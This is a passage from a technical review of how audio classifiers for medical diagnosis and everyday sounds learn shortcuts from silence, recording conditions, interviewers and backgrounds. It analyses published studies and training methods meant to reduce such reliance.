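The choice of interviewer can have the same effect. If a nurse interviews the patients and a student interviews the volunteers, the interviewer's voice predicts the diagnosis. Recruitment can also cause this problem, since patients from a memory clinic may be older than volunteers who answer an advertisement, and age changes the voice. Testing on a random split of the recordings doesn't reveal these problems, because the training and test sets share them.

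### Alzheimer's detection from silence

The English recordings that Alzheimer's researchers use most come from the Pitt corpus, a collection in which patients and healthy controls describe the same drawing. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the timestamps in the transcripts to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silence. They kept one recording per person and trained wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised speech network, to detect Alzheimer's. It was right 98.9% of the time with only the silence, 97.2% with whole recordings and 90.3% with only the participant's speech.

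In another experiment, the researchers trained the network on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It guessed with 83.1% accuracy whether the person being interviewed had Alzheimer's. This may be because interviewers talk differently to a confused patient, but the same procedure reached only 64.1% on Mandarin recordings of the same task.

Liu and colleagues suspected background noise, so they repeated the first experiment after removing steady noise and evening out the volume. They also tested the Mandarin recordings and two contest datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo, which contain Pitt recordings that the contests' organisers had already cleaned.

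| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned by Liu and colleagues | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | | 61.3% |

The silence column is easier to interpret alongside the *majority-class baseline*, the score for giving everyone the most common answer. Of the 267 people in the Pitt experiments, 168 had Alzheimer's, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. The network's score on the cleaned silence was close to that, so the silence contained essentially no information it could use. The Mandarin result is also close to its baseline. In ADReSSo, the two groups are nearly equal in size and the baseline is about 51%, so the silence may still contain some information about the diagnosis.

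### What noise removal did to generalisation

These results seem to recommend cleaning the recordings before training. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, tested whether classifiers trained on cleaned versions of Pitt work on other recordings. Their outside test was the Lu corpus, 56 unprocessed recordings of other people describing the same drawing. They measured performance with the F1 score, which for one class is

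$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the members of the class that the classifier finds, $FP$ the outsiders it wrongly includes and $FN$ the members it misses. *Macro-F1* is the plain average over the classes.

Classifiers trained on cleaned datasets often scored better on held-out recordings from the same dataset but worse on Lu. The best result on Lu, a macro-F1 of 0.745, came from training on the original, noisy Pitt recordings. Part of the problem was a mismatch between clean training audio and noisy test audio. When Sun and colleagues cleaned Pitt with each of five noise-removal programs, the classifier did better on Lu if they cleaned Lu with the same program. It still never did as well as with no cleaning, which suggests that the programs also damaged useful information in the speech.

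Surprisingly, the classifier trained on the Pitt dataset transferred best, despite that dataset's well-known shortcut. This is probably because it hardly used the shortcut. It scored about the same on held-out recordings whether the Pitt audio was noisy or clean, while Liu and colleagues' network lost 15 points after cleaning. Liu and colleagues had retrained wav2vec 2.0 itself, whereas Sun and colleagues trained only a small classifier on the output of a fixed pretrained network, which may have made it less likely to learn the noise.

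The Lu corpus also has only 56 recordings, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Sun and colleagues saw similar patterns with three kinds of classifier, but they tested all three on those same recordings.

Age also complicates the comparison. People aged 75 or over made 118 of the 309 Alzheimer's recordings in Pitt but only 20 of the 243 control recordings, so a classifier can do fairly well by recognising old voices. The ADReSS organisers removed this confounder by choosing equal numbers of patients and controls of each sex in each age band. If the patients in Lu are older than the controls, training on Pitt would have an unfair advantage over training on ADReSS, but not over training on the cleaned version of Pitt, which contains the same people.

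Sun and colleagues' clearest evidence that cleaning changes a model's answers comes from Kimi-Audio, an audio language model, which takes both audio and text as input. Without training it on these data, they asked it whether each Pitt speaker had dementia. Its F1 scores were 0.67 for patients and 0.66 for controls on the original recordings, and 0.73 and 0.45 on cleaned versions. These scores imply that it diagnosed dementia in about 46% of the original recordings and 78% of the cleaned ones.

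### Five more tests of silence

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar problems in five other corpora. DAIC contains interviews about depression. Jouaiti and Ma call it DAIC-WOZ but use the extended version, which has 275 people. TORGO has speakers with and without dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used in speech. Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL cover Parkinson's disease. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifier's task there was to identify the recording site.

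For each corpus, they trained a classifier on the first second of each recording, the full recording, or only the stretches where software detected no speech. They then repeated this after removing noise from the audio. They tried three ways of turning audio into numbers: ComParE, which has 6,373 acoustic measurements, eGeMAPS, which has 88, and the representation computed by wav2vec 2.0. The table gives F1 scores weighted by class size.

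| Corpus | Features | First second | Full | Silence | Cleaned first second | Cleaned full | Cleaned silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | ComParE | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC | ComParE | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
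| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MDVR-KCL | ComParE | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | ComParE | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
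| UCLASS (site) | ComParE | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

In Jouaiti and Ma's table, silence did as well as or better than the full recording in 5 of 12 comparisons on the original audio from the four corpora where the task was to detect an illness. All five were in TORGO and DAIC. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that silence frequently did as well as full recordings across all the datasets.

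The DAIC scores mean little without a baseline. Of its 275 participants, 209 were not depressed. A program that always answered "not depressed" would have an F1 of $2 \times 209 / (2 \times 209 + 66) = 0.86$ for that class and zero for the depressed class, so its weighted F1 would be

$$\frac{209}{275} \times 0.86 + \frac{66}{275} \times 0 \approx 0.66$$

Many of the DAIC scores are close to this baseline, and several are below it. The baseline for the actual test set, a fifth of the participants, could also be several points higher or lower. Silence may therefore have matched full audio in DAIC only because neither helped much. The first second and the full interview also had identical scores with all three sets of features, which is odd and could be the result of a processing error.

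TORGO has the opposite problem, with high scores but only 15 speakers. Jouaiti and Ma tested on about three of them, so one unusual speaker could change the result a great deal. The finding is more credible because of independent evidence from Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022). *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech* tested each TORGO speaker in turn after training on all the others. Five of its seven classifiers were 20 to 29 percentage points more accurate on the non-speech between utterances than on the speech. One of them identified every speaker's group correctly from the non-speech, compared with 71.1% accuracy from the speech.

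Schu and colleagues also estimated that speech in TORGO was on average 2.1 decibels louder than the noise for controls and 4.0 decibels quieter for patients. Weak voices among the patients could explain some of that gap, but not why the classifiers did so well when nobody was speaking.

In Jouaiti and Ma's experiments, the TORGO classifier relied most on measures of loudness, which depend on the microphone's position and settings as well as the voice. Giving every recording the same average loudness did not solve the problem, as the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence. Noise removal lowered the scores on silence to between 0.71 and 0.74, while scores on the full recordings were at least 0.84.

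MDVR-KCL does not fit the main finding. With ComParE features, the classifier scored 0.52 on silence, about what guessing would give, and 0.87 on the full recordings. After noise removal, its score on silence rose to 0.87. Noise removal could have made some hidden cue easier to detect, but chance is a simpler explanation because the test set had only about seven people. Neurovoz partly fits the main finding. Before noise removal, scores on silence were not far below those on full recordings. Noise removal lowered the silence scores to between 0.48 and 0.62, while scores on full recordings were still about 0.7. This is consistent with the classifier using both noise and real evidence in the speech.

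The UCLASS result shows that these features can reveal where someone made a recording, with a score of up to 0.89 from silence alone. Jouaiti and Ma do not report how many recordings came from each site, so that score has no baseline either. The result is not evidence about diagnosing stuttering, but if researchers recorded patients at one site and controls at another, a classifier could use the same information as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

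### Questions that reveal the diagnosis

An interviewer's words can also reveal the diagnosis. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on only the participant's words or only the interviewer's words from transcripts of depression interviews. On ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus, one classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. On the original DAIC-WOZ corpus of 189 interviews, a second classifier scored 0.88 with the interviewer's words and 0.85 with the participant's.

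In DAIC-WOZ, an animated character called Ellie asks the questions, and a hidden person chooses them from a list of 191 prompts based on what the participant has just said. If a participant mentions seeing a therapist, Ellie may ask whether therapy is useful. Watawana and colleagues found that their classifier concentrated on a few prompts about therapy and coping. An earlier analysis, *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), had traced the cue mostly to the later part of the interview, where Ellie asks more personal questions about mental health. A classifier that learns who is already in therapy would be little use for finding people whose depression nobody has noticed.

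Those scores come from development data, which Watawana and colleagues also used to choose the best version of each classifier. Results on the official test data are less consistent. On DAIC-WOZ, the first classifier did better with the participant's words (0.68) than with the interviewer's (0.53). On the extended corpus, it did better with the interviewer's words (0.56) than with the participant's (0.40), because it had learned nothing useful from the participant's words. Always answering "not depressed" would have scored about 0.41.

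### When a pause is a symptom

A classifier that works on silence may be detecting symptoms rather than an artefact. People with Alzheimer's disease may pause to search for a word, and dysarthria can affect breathing. In deepfake detection, too, some of the evidence in silence was real.

Symptoms are an unlikely explanation for the Pitt result. Liu and colleagues joined all the silences in a recording end to end, so the network did not receive the length of each pause. It might have detected the joins, which are more frequent when pauses are short, but accuracy fell to the baseline after noise removal, which left the joins in place. Noise removal could also have erased faint breaths, but Mandarin-speaking patients breathe and hesitate too, and their silence did not help the network, although that test had only 65 recordings.

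The evidence from TORGO is less certain. Jouaiti and Ma's software labeled a stretch of audio as speech only at a confidence of 80% or more, so the "silence" may have included some weak or slurred speech. It would also have included audible breathing.

The best way to separate symptoms from artefacts is to break the link between diagnosis and recording conditions. Researchers could train a classifier on the original recordings, then test it on new patients recorded in the controls' room with the controls' equipment, and on new controls recorded in the patients' room. The classifier has learned something about the illness if its predictions still match the diagnoses, and an artefact if they depend on the room instead. Researchers used the same logic in the deepfake experiments when they moved planted noise from fake clips to genuine ones.

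Where new recordings are impossible, researchers could replace the sound in every pause with the same artificial noise while keeping each pause's length. A classifier trained and tested on only the pauses could then use their timing but not the sound of the room. Researchers could also test a classifier on audio from before the participant enters the room, which cannot contain a symptom. The first second of the MDVR-KCL recordings comes close to this. Jouaiti and Ma listened to it and found only silence, setup noise or the experimenter's faint voice. Classification from that second of the original audio scored between 0.54 and 0.67. With about seven test speakers, those scores are too low to settle whether the recording conditions help a classifier.

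### The COVID-19 study and matching

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported that they could detect infection from a cough or a voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found 93 papers with encouraging results by July 2022, as they report in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. For their own study, part of the British government's pandemic response, they collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Participants coughed, breathed out sharply and read a sentence aloud. The researchers fixed their analyses and their division of the data in advance, so they could not choose a favourable comparison afterwards.

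Even this large study had a severe recruitment problem. Some participants came from NHS Test and Trace, which mainly tested people who had symptoms or had met an infected person. Others came from REACT-1, a survey of randomly chosen people. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, counted the results in the first 37,018 usable submissions:

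| Recruited through | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

Anyone who knew only how a participant was recruited could have guessed the test result correctly 97% of the time. Recruitment also exaggerated the link between infection and symptoms. In the whole study, the correlation between having any symptom and being infected was 0.66, compared with an estimated 0.15 in the general population. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting people who sounded ill, whatever the cause.

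Coppock and colleagues dealt with this by *matching*, which means choosing equal numbers of infected and uninfected people with the same values of each confounder. An invented example with 200 people and one confounder shows how it works:

| | Infected, before | Not infected, before | Infected, after | Not infected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| No cough | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 |

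Before matching, a program that labels everyone with a cough as infected and everyone else as uninfected correctly classifies 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. To match the groups, a researcher keeps all 30 uninfected people with a cough and randomly picks 30 of the 90 infected people with a cough, then matches the people without a cough in the same way. The program now correctly classifies 40 of the remaining 80 people, which is no better than chance. A classifier that detected some other effect of the virus would still do better. Matching removes 120 people from the test.

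In the real study, two people counted as a match only if they shared a recruitment channel, ten-year age band and gender, and gave the same answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom. Matching reduced the test set from 11,121 people to 1,814.

The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen infected person higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their best-known comparison is between an AUC of 0.846 with a random split and 0.619 with the matched test set, but the two classifiers had different training sets. A single classifier scored 0.800 on the larger test set and 0.619 on the matched people within it, so matching lowered the AUC by about 0.18. Predicting infection only from whether a participant had any symptom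 would have given an AUC of 0.85 across the whole study, about the same as the audio classifier's score with a random split.

Matching can remove only recorded confounders. Pigoli and colleagues trained a simple model on participants' personal details and symptoms, without audio, and its AUC fell from 0.95 on a random split to 0.59 on the matched test set. The model still did slightly better than guessing, presumably because it used details that were not matched, such as fever or loss of smell. An audio classifier in the same comparison fell from 0.80 to 0.60, so its remaining accuracy may also reflect such details. Coppock and colleagues ran two exploratory analyses of this remaining accuracy, which suggested unmeasured confounders but were inconclusive.

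The researchers matched people on cough, even though COVID-19 causes coughing, because people can report a cough without an audio classifier and the researchers wanted to know what a recording could add. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake for a study of Alzheimer's to match people on how often they paused if pauses were among the symptoms the classifier was supposed to detect.

They also compared audio directly with a symptom checklist, using a test set that resembled the general population, where 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The audio classifier had an AUC of 0.733, and a model using the checklist and basic personal details had 0.757. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.787. The improvement is small but statistically clear, so the title's "no evidence" is a little too strong if it means that audio added nothing.

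Whether a gain of that size matters depends on how people use the test. Coppock and colleagues calculated the expected benefit per test, in infections prevented. If a missed infection does no extra harm, their formula reduces to

$$\text{EU} = \pi\,(R - \varepsilon)\,\text{sens} - (1 - \pi)\,\varepsilon\,(1 - \text{spec})$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of people infected, $R$ is the number of others each would infect, and $\varepsilon$ is the harm of isolating one person, measured in infections. Sensitivity (sens) is the share of infected people the test catches, and specificity (spec) is the share of uninfected people it clears. For example, suppose $\pi = 2\%$, $R = 1$, and a symptom checklist has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. If isolating one person does as much harm as 0.02 infections, testing 1,000 people has a net benefit equal to preventing about 9 infections. If isolating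 one person does as much harm as 0.2 infections, the same tests do net harm equal to about 29 infections. When the researchers used this measure to compare the checklist with and without audio, neither was better in every setting.

Matching after recruitment discarded most of the test set, and better recruitment could have prevented some of this loss. Only 962 of the first 37,018 submissions came from uninfected people recruited through Test and Trace, partly because people with symptoms who tested negative joined the study much less often than those who tested positive. Pigoli and colleagues advise future studies to watch for such imbalances while collecting data and to recruit more people from the missing groups.

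## Sound classifiers that learn the background, and training methods against it

Clinical classifiers can learn the noise of a consulting room. Classifiers that label everyday sounds, such as barking dogs, sirens or birdsong, can also learn any background that tends to accompany the target sound.

Audio makes the problem hard to avoid because sounds add together. In a photograph, a robin covers some pixels and the tree behind it covers others. A microphone in a windy garden picks up the robin and the wind at once, so every sample of the waveform is a sum:

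$$x(t) = s(t) + b(t)$$

Here $s$ is the foreground sound, $b$ is the background, and $x$ is the recording. The classifier receives only $x$, so if every robin recording contains wind, it never receives a robin's sound without wind.

### Switching the background

Because sounds add, researchers can also put any background behind any sound. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, used this to build a test of how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. They took clips from five public collections, paired each foreground class with four unrelated background classes, and mixed five-second clips:

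$$x_\text{mix} = x_\text{fg} + \alpha \, 10^{(L_\text{fg} - L_\text{bg} - 8)/20} \, x_\text{bg}$$

$L_\text{fg}$ and $L_\text{bg}$ are the loudness of the foreground and background sounds in decibels. With $\alpha = 1$, the background is 8 decibels quieter than the foreground, a typical margin in noisy everyday places. Annotators then rejected mixtures in which the sounds were hard to tell apart or something unexpected was audible, leaving 16,378 of the original 50,116.

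The test is *few-shot*, meaning that a classifier gets one or five labelled examples of each new class and has to label further clips. In the matched condition, the test clips of a class have the same kinds of background as its labelled examples. In the switched condition, the backgrounds differ, and a test clip may have a background that accompanied a different class. For example, the labelled coughs might have church bells in the background, while the test coughs have a siren.

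The table gives accuracy with five labelled examples, first with matched and then with switched backgrounds. The two small networks learned from SpurAudio's training classes, and the other four are large pretrained models whose parameters the researchers left unchanged. ProtoNet averages the representations of each class's examples and assigns a test clip to the class with the nearest average. DN4 compares local parts of the representations. Proto-LP uses similarities among the clips to spread labels from the examples through the whole test batch.

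| Network | ProtoNet | DN4 | Proto-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64 (small) | 71.9%, 61.2% | 80.6%, 72.6% | 56.6%, 54.6% |
| ResNet12 (small) | 79.3%, 68.9% | 84.1%, 78.4% | 60.8%, 57.7% |
| CLAP | 95.3%, 87.0% | 95.0%, 85.9% | 97.4%, 95.7% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1%, 80.0% | 91.3%, 78.7% | 97.5%, 95.1% |
| AST | 95.9%, 87.4% | 95.2%, 87.1% | 97.6%, 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.7%, 85.0% | 92.7%, 83.0% | 98.2%, 96.7% |

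Large pretrained models were also affected. With ProtoNet, Qwen2-Audio's error rate nearly tripled, from 5.3% to 15.0%, even though the model has seven billion parameters and its pretraining data covered SpurAudio's classes. Proto-LP lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points on the large models, but it was inaccurate on the small networks. It also needs many test clips at once, so it wouldn't work for an alarm that has to identify each sound as it happens.

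Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain these differences geometrically. They argue that a new background mostly changes the length of a representation vector and not its direction, so methods that compare only directions should hold up better. Their results on the large models don't support this prediction. When the backgrounds switched, a classifier that compares only directions lost 8.7 to 12.2 points, slightly more than an ordinary linear classifier on each of the four models. BPA, which processes the test clips together as Proto-LP does, lost 9.5 to 12.3 points, so processing them together is not enough to prevent such losses. Why Proto-LP does so well is still unclear.

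The researchers tested some classifiers on clips with no background, to check whether switched backgrounds lowered accuracy only by interfering. Accuracy was higher than with switched backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. The classifiers were probably using the matched backgrounds as a shortcut, because if backgrounds only interfered, removing them should have helped at least as much as matching them. Part of the drop from matched backgrounds to none could be domain shift, because the labelled examples still had backgrounds and the test clips did not.

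Extra labelled examples helped less when the backgrounds were switched. Going from one example per class to five raised ProtoNet's accuracy on Conv64 by 19.8 points with matched backgrounds but only 11.3 points with switched ones. The extra examples also give the classifier more chances to learn which background goes with which class.

### Finding a shortcut without knowing what it is

Switching backgrounds, as SpurAudio does, requires knowing which ones to switch, and a developer with a new dataset usually doesn't know this. Bolaños and colleagues designed five similar experiments, including the one with liquids and women's voices, to test a way of discovering shortcuts from a classifier's behaviour.

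Their method masks different 100-millisecond pieces of a clip and records how the classifier's output changes. A simple model learns to predict the output from the pattern of masks, which shows how much each piece matters to the classifier. The method keeps the most important tenth of the clip and silences the rest. Six audio language models then describe what remains. A text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring sounds for each class. The method keeps a sound if at least three of the six audio models mentioned it, and a person then decides whether each remaining sound belongs to the class.

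In each of the five experiments, the target sound was paired with a companion sound in one classifier's training clips but not in the other's. The table shows how well both classifiers did on test clips with and without the companion sound. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion: tested with, without | Trained without companion: tested with, without | Companion found |
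|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943, 0.868 | 0.801, 0.899 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889, 0.713 | 0.845, 0.762 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897, 0.767 | 0.813, 0.807 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847, 0.579 | 0.829, 0.829 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791, 0.797 | 0.821, 0.856 | None |

Four of the five classifiers trained with a companion sound did significantly worse without it, which the researchers took as evidence of a shortcut. The exception was the dog classifier, for which the method correctly found no clock shortcut. The method named three of the four shortcuts directly. For birds it gave only "Continuous Sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to realise that this meant wind.

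The evidence that the bird classifier learned a shortcut is also the weakest of the four. Even the classifier trained without wind scored 0.083 higher on birds with wind, which could account for nearly half of the other classifier's fall of 0.176. Laughter, by contrast, made applause harder to recognize for the classifier trained without laughter, so the other classifier's fall of 0.075 understates how much it relied on laughter.

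The method looks for important moments, so it should work best on shortcuts that come and go, like a laugh. If wind or microphone hiss runs through the whole clip, no particular moment stands out. The human judgement at the end can also be difficult. For applause without laughter, the method found "Crowd Noise", and 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related labels. Whether a crowd is irrelevant to applause depends on what the developer wants the classifier to do.

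### Giving sounds new backgrounds

Once developers know about a misleading background, the most direct remedy is *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the recordings. If they draw a new background $b'$ at random for each foreground sound, regardless of its label $y$, the new background carries no information about the label:

$$P(y \mid b') = P(y)$$

*Robust Bioacoustic Detection via Richly Labelled Synthetic Soundscape Augmentation* (2025) describes a training method for detecting little owl calls. The researchers mixed owl calls at random loudness into randomly chosen recordings of real background noise to make ten-second training clips. Because software placed each call, it could also label the call's exact time and frequencies.

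*BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), a project on recognising animal sounds, altered its training clips in two ways. It added noise to 40% of clips, at between about 1/300 and ten times the power of the original sound. For detection tasks, it also replaced the animal with background noise in 15% of clips and changed the correct answer to "absent". These examples penalise a network that reports an animal whenever it detects a typical background. One noise collection came from city recordings, so the researchers first removed clips containing animals.

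Adding noise to an ordinary field recording has a weakness that follows from the sum at the start of this section. The altered clip is

$$x(t) + b'(t) = s(t) + b(t) + b'(t)$$

and the original wind is still in it. Loud new noise may mask the wind, but it may mask the bird as well. This is one reason why routine noise augmentation did not stop deepfake detectors from learning planted noise as a shortcut. To break the correlation properly, developers need foreground sounds recorded without the background, or software that can separate the two without leaving traces of its own.

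Augmentation can also vary the voice. *SISER* (Choi, Kang and Kim, 2026) reports results for recognising four emotions in speech from people who were not in the training data. One network scored 51.15% when trained on the original clips and 59.91% when the training set also included copies at four other speeds, which change the pitch and pace of each voice. The copies made the training set five times as large, so some of the gain may come from the extra training data rather than from less dependence on particular voices.

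### Rebalancing the training data

Rebalancing leaves the recordings alone and changes how much each one counts. Suppose that 90 of 100 café recordings come from phone A and 10 from phone B, while for 100 park recordings the numbers are reversed. A developer can give each recording with label $y$ and phone $b$ the weight

$$w(y, b) = \frac{P(y)\,P(b)}{P(y, b)}$$

The common combinations get a weight of $0.25/0.45 \approx 0.56$ and the rare ones $0.25/0.05 = 5$. Each of the four combinations then counts as much as 50 recordings, and the phone no longer predicts the place. Sampling recordings from the rare combinations more often has the same effect.

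Reweighting fails when the training data lacks a combination of sound and background. Every liquid clip in the collection built by Bolaños and colleagues had a woman speaking, so no weights could have taught the network what liquids sound like without a woman's voice. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that many remedies also depend on training examples that already break the correlation. Even when a rare combination is present, giving ten recordings five times the weight doesn't make them more varied, and a large network may memorise them.

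Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, measured what balanced sampling contributes in speech. They synthesised 120 sentences in ten speaking styles and 24 voices of varying gender, age and accent. They trained a small add-on for the speech network WavLM, with each voice equally common in every training batch. The training also included a penalty designed to separate words, voice and style into different parts of the representation.

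They measured unfairness by the *accent gap*, the difference between accents in how well the representation distinguished the sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.041 in the original network and 0.019 with the full method. Removing balanced sampling from the full method raised the gap to 0.029, and removing the separation penalty raised it to 0.034. Balancing therefore accounted for a good part of the improvement, but the penalty mattered more. All of the voices came from a single synthesiser, whose accents may differ from those of real speakers.

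### Training against a second classifier

Adversarial training tries to remove an irrelevant detail from the representation itself. Meng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Invariant Training via Adversarial Learning*, used it to make a speech recogniser less sensitive to who is talking. Their system has three parts:

- A *feature extractor*, the first layers of the recogniser, turns the audio into a representation.
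- The rest of the recogniser identifies speech sounds from that representation.
- A *speaker classifier* tries to tell from the same representation which of 87 training speakers is talking.

The speaker classifier learns in the ordinary way, by lowering its own loss $L_\text{speaker}$. The recogniser, including the feature extractor, learns to lower

$$L_\text{total} = L_\text{speech} - \lambda L_\text{speaker}$$

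where $L_\text{speech}$ is the penalty for misidentified speech sounds. The minus sign rewards the feature extractor for making speakers hard to identify, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. At each step, the extractor's parameters $\theta_f$ move by

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu \left( \frac{\partial L_\text{speech}}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_\text{speaker}}{\partial \theta_f} \right)$$

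with $\mu$ as the step size. Programmers implement this with a *gradient reversal layer*, which passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal by $-\lambda$ on its way back. With $\lambda = 3$, the word error rate (WER) on real noisy recordings fell from 17.84% to 16.95%, and on simulated ones from 17.72% to 16.54%.

These gains are small and may not come from removing speaker information. *To Reverse the Gradient or Not* (2018) compared adversarial training with its opposite, in which the recogniser is trained to make speakers easier to identify. According to a later summary in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* (Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues, 2019), both improved recognition only slightly.

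Gradient reversal also has a loophole: the extractor can satisfy it by making the speaker classifier wrong in a consistent way. *Speaker-invariant Affective Representation Learning via Adversarial Training* (2019) points out that the representation of one speaker may just come to resemble that of another with a similar voice. An alternative is to reward uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the speaker classifier's probabilities $p_k$:

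$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is highest when the classifier considers every speaker equally likely, so a confident wrong answer earns nothing.

Choi and colleagues tested this on emotion recognition, using a much stronger speaker classifier than earlier studies had. Accuracy on the test speakers was 56.46% without adversarial training, 56.95% with gradient reversal and 60.63% with the entropy objective. Their validation results cast doubt on the improvement. They report averages over ten speakers of 59.22% without adversarial training and 62.73% with the entropy objective, but the ten scores they list for the entropy objective average only 59.56%. The entropy objective did better for only four of the ten speakers. To show the benefit of the stronger speaker classifier, they used only one of the ten, a supposedly typical speaker on whom their method scored highest.

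Mi, Ma and Toda (2026), in *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, provide somewhat better evidence for ordinary gradient reversal. They tested emotion recognisers on languages absent from the emotion training data. Removing the adversarial objective lowered average recall from 82.26% to 80.11%, and recall fell in all nine combinations of languages. However, the combinations share three test sets, and the French one has only 42 clips. Each French result fell by about 2.1 points, roughly the effect of getting one more clip wrong. The Mandarin falls of 1.7 to 2.2 points are more convincing because that test set has 1,400 clips.

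### Penalising similarity to another network

Adversarial training needs speaker labels for the training recordings. In *Anti-Transfer Learning for Task Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks for Speech Processing*, Guizzo, Weyde and Tarroni (2020) proposed a method that needs only a network already trained on the unwanted task. To train an emotion recogniser that doesn't depend on the speaker, for example, they start from a speaker recogniser with the same design. They feed each clip to both networks and penalise the new one for processing it similarly.

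At a chosen layer, each network produces a set of *feature maps*, grids of numbers that show where in the spectrogram a certain pattern occurs. The method multiplies every pair of maps together to find out which patterns tend to occur in the same places:

$$G_{ij} = F_i \cdot F_j$$

It then compares the resulting table $G_t$ for the network in training with the table $G_p$ for the finished network, and adds a penalty to the training objective:

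$$L_\text{AT} = \beta \left( \frac{G_p \cdot G_t}{\lVert G_p \rVert \, \lVert G_t \rVert} \right)^2$$

With $\beta = 1$, which worked best, the penalty ranges from 0 for unrelated tables to 1 for tables with identical proportions.

Guizzo and colleagues tested speech and music classifiers. The table gives accuracy for ordinary training, for training that starts from the parameters of the unwanted network, and for anti-transfer.

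| Target task | Unwanted task | Ordinary | Started from unwanted | Anti-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, new speakers | Speaker | 57.2% | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| Emotion, new speakers | Words | 57.2% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| Quality of a musical note, new instruments | Instrument | 22.8% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| Spoken digits, no added noise | Type of noise | 95.3% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

The largest gains came when the test used new speakers or instruments, as expected if the method reduces dependence on familiar ones. When the researchers reversed the penalty to reward similarity in three other tests, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. The comparison with ordinary training gives anti-transfer an advantage, because the researchers trained a version for each of 13 layers and reported the one with the best validation score, but made no such selection for ordinary training. The best layer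 varied between tasks, and applying the penalty to three layers at once gave worse results than ordinary training.

Anti-transfer took about 2.8 times as long as ordinary training and needed more memory, since both networks process every clip. It also doesn't guarantee that the unwanted information is gone, because a network could satisfy the penalty by representing a speaker's identity differently from the pretrained speaker recogniser. Shamsaie and Modarressi's separation penalty is a recent, related method, but it compares parts of a single network and keeps the information about the voice.

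### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a network can do well overall while failing on a small group, such as birds recorded without wind. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

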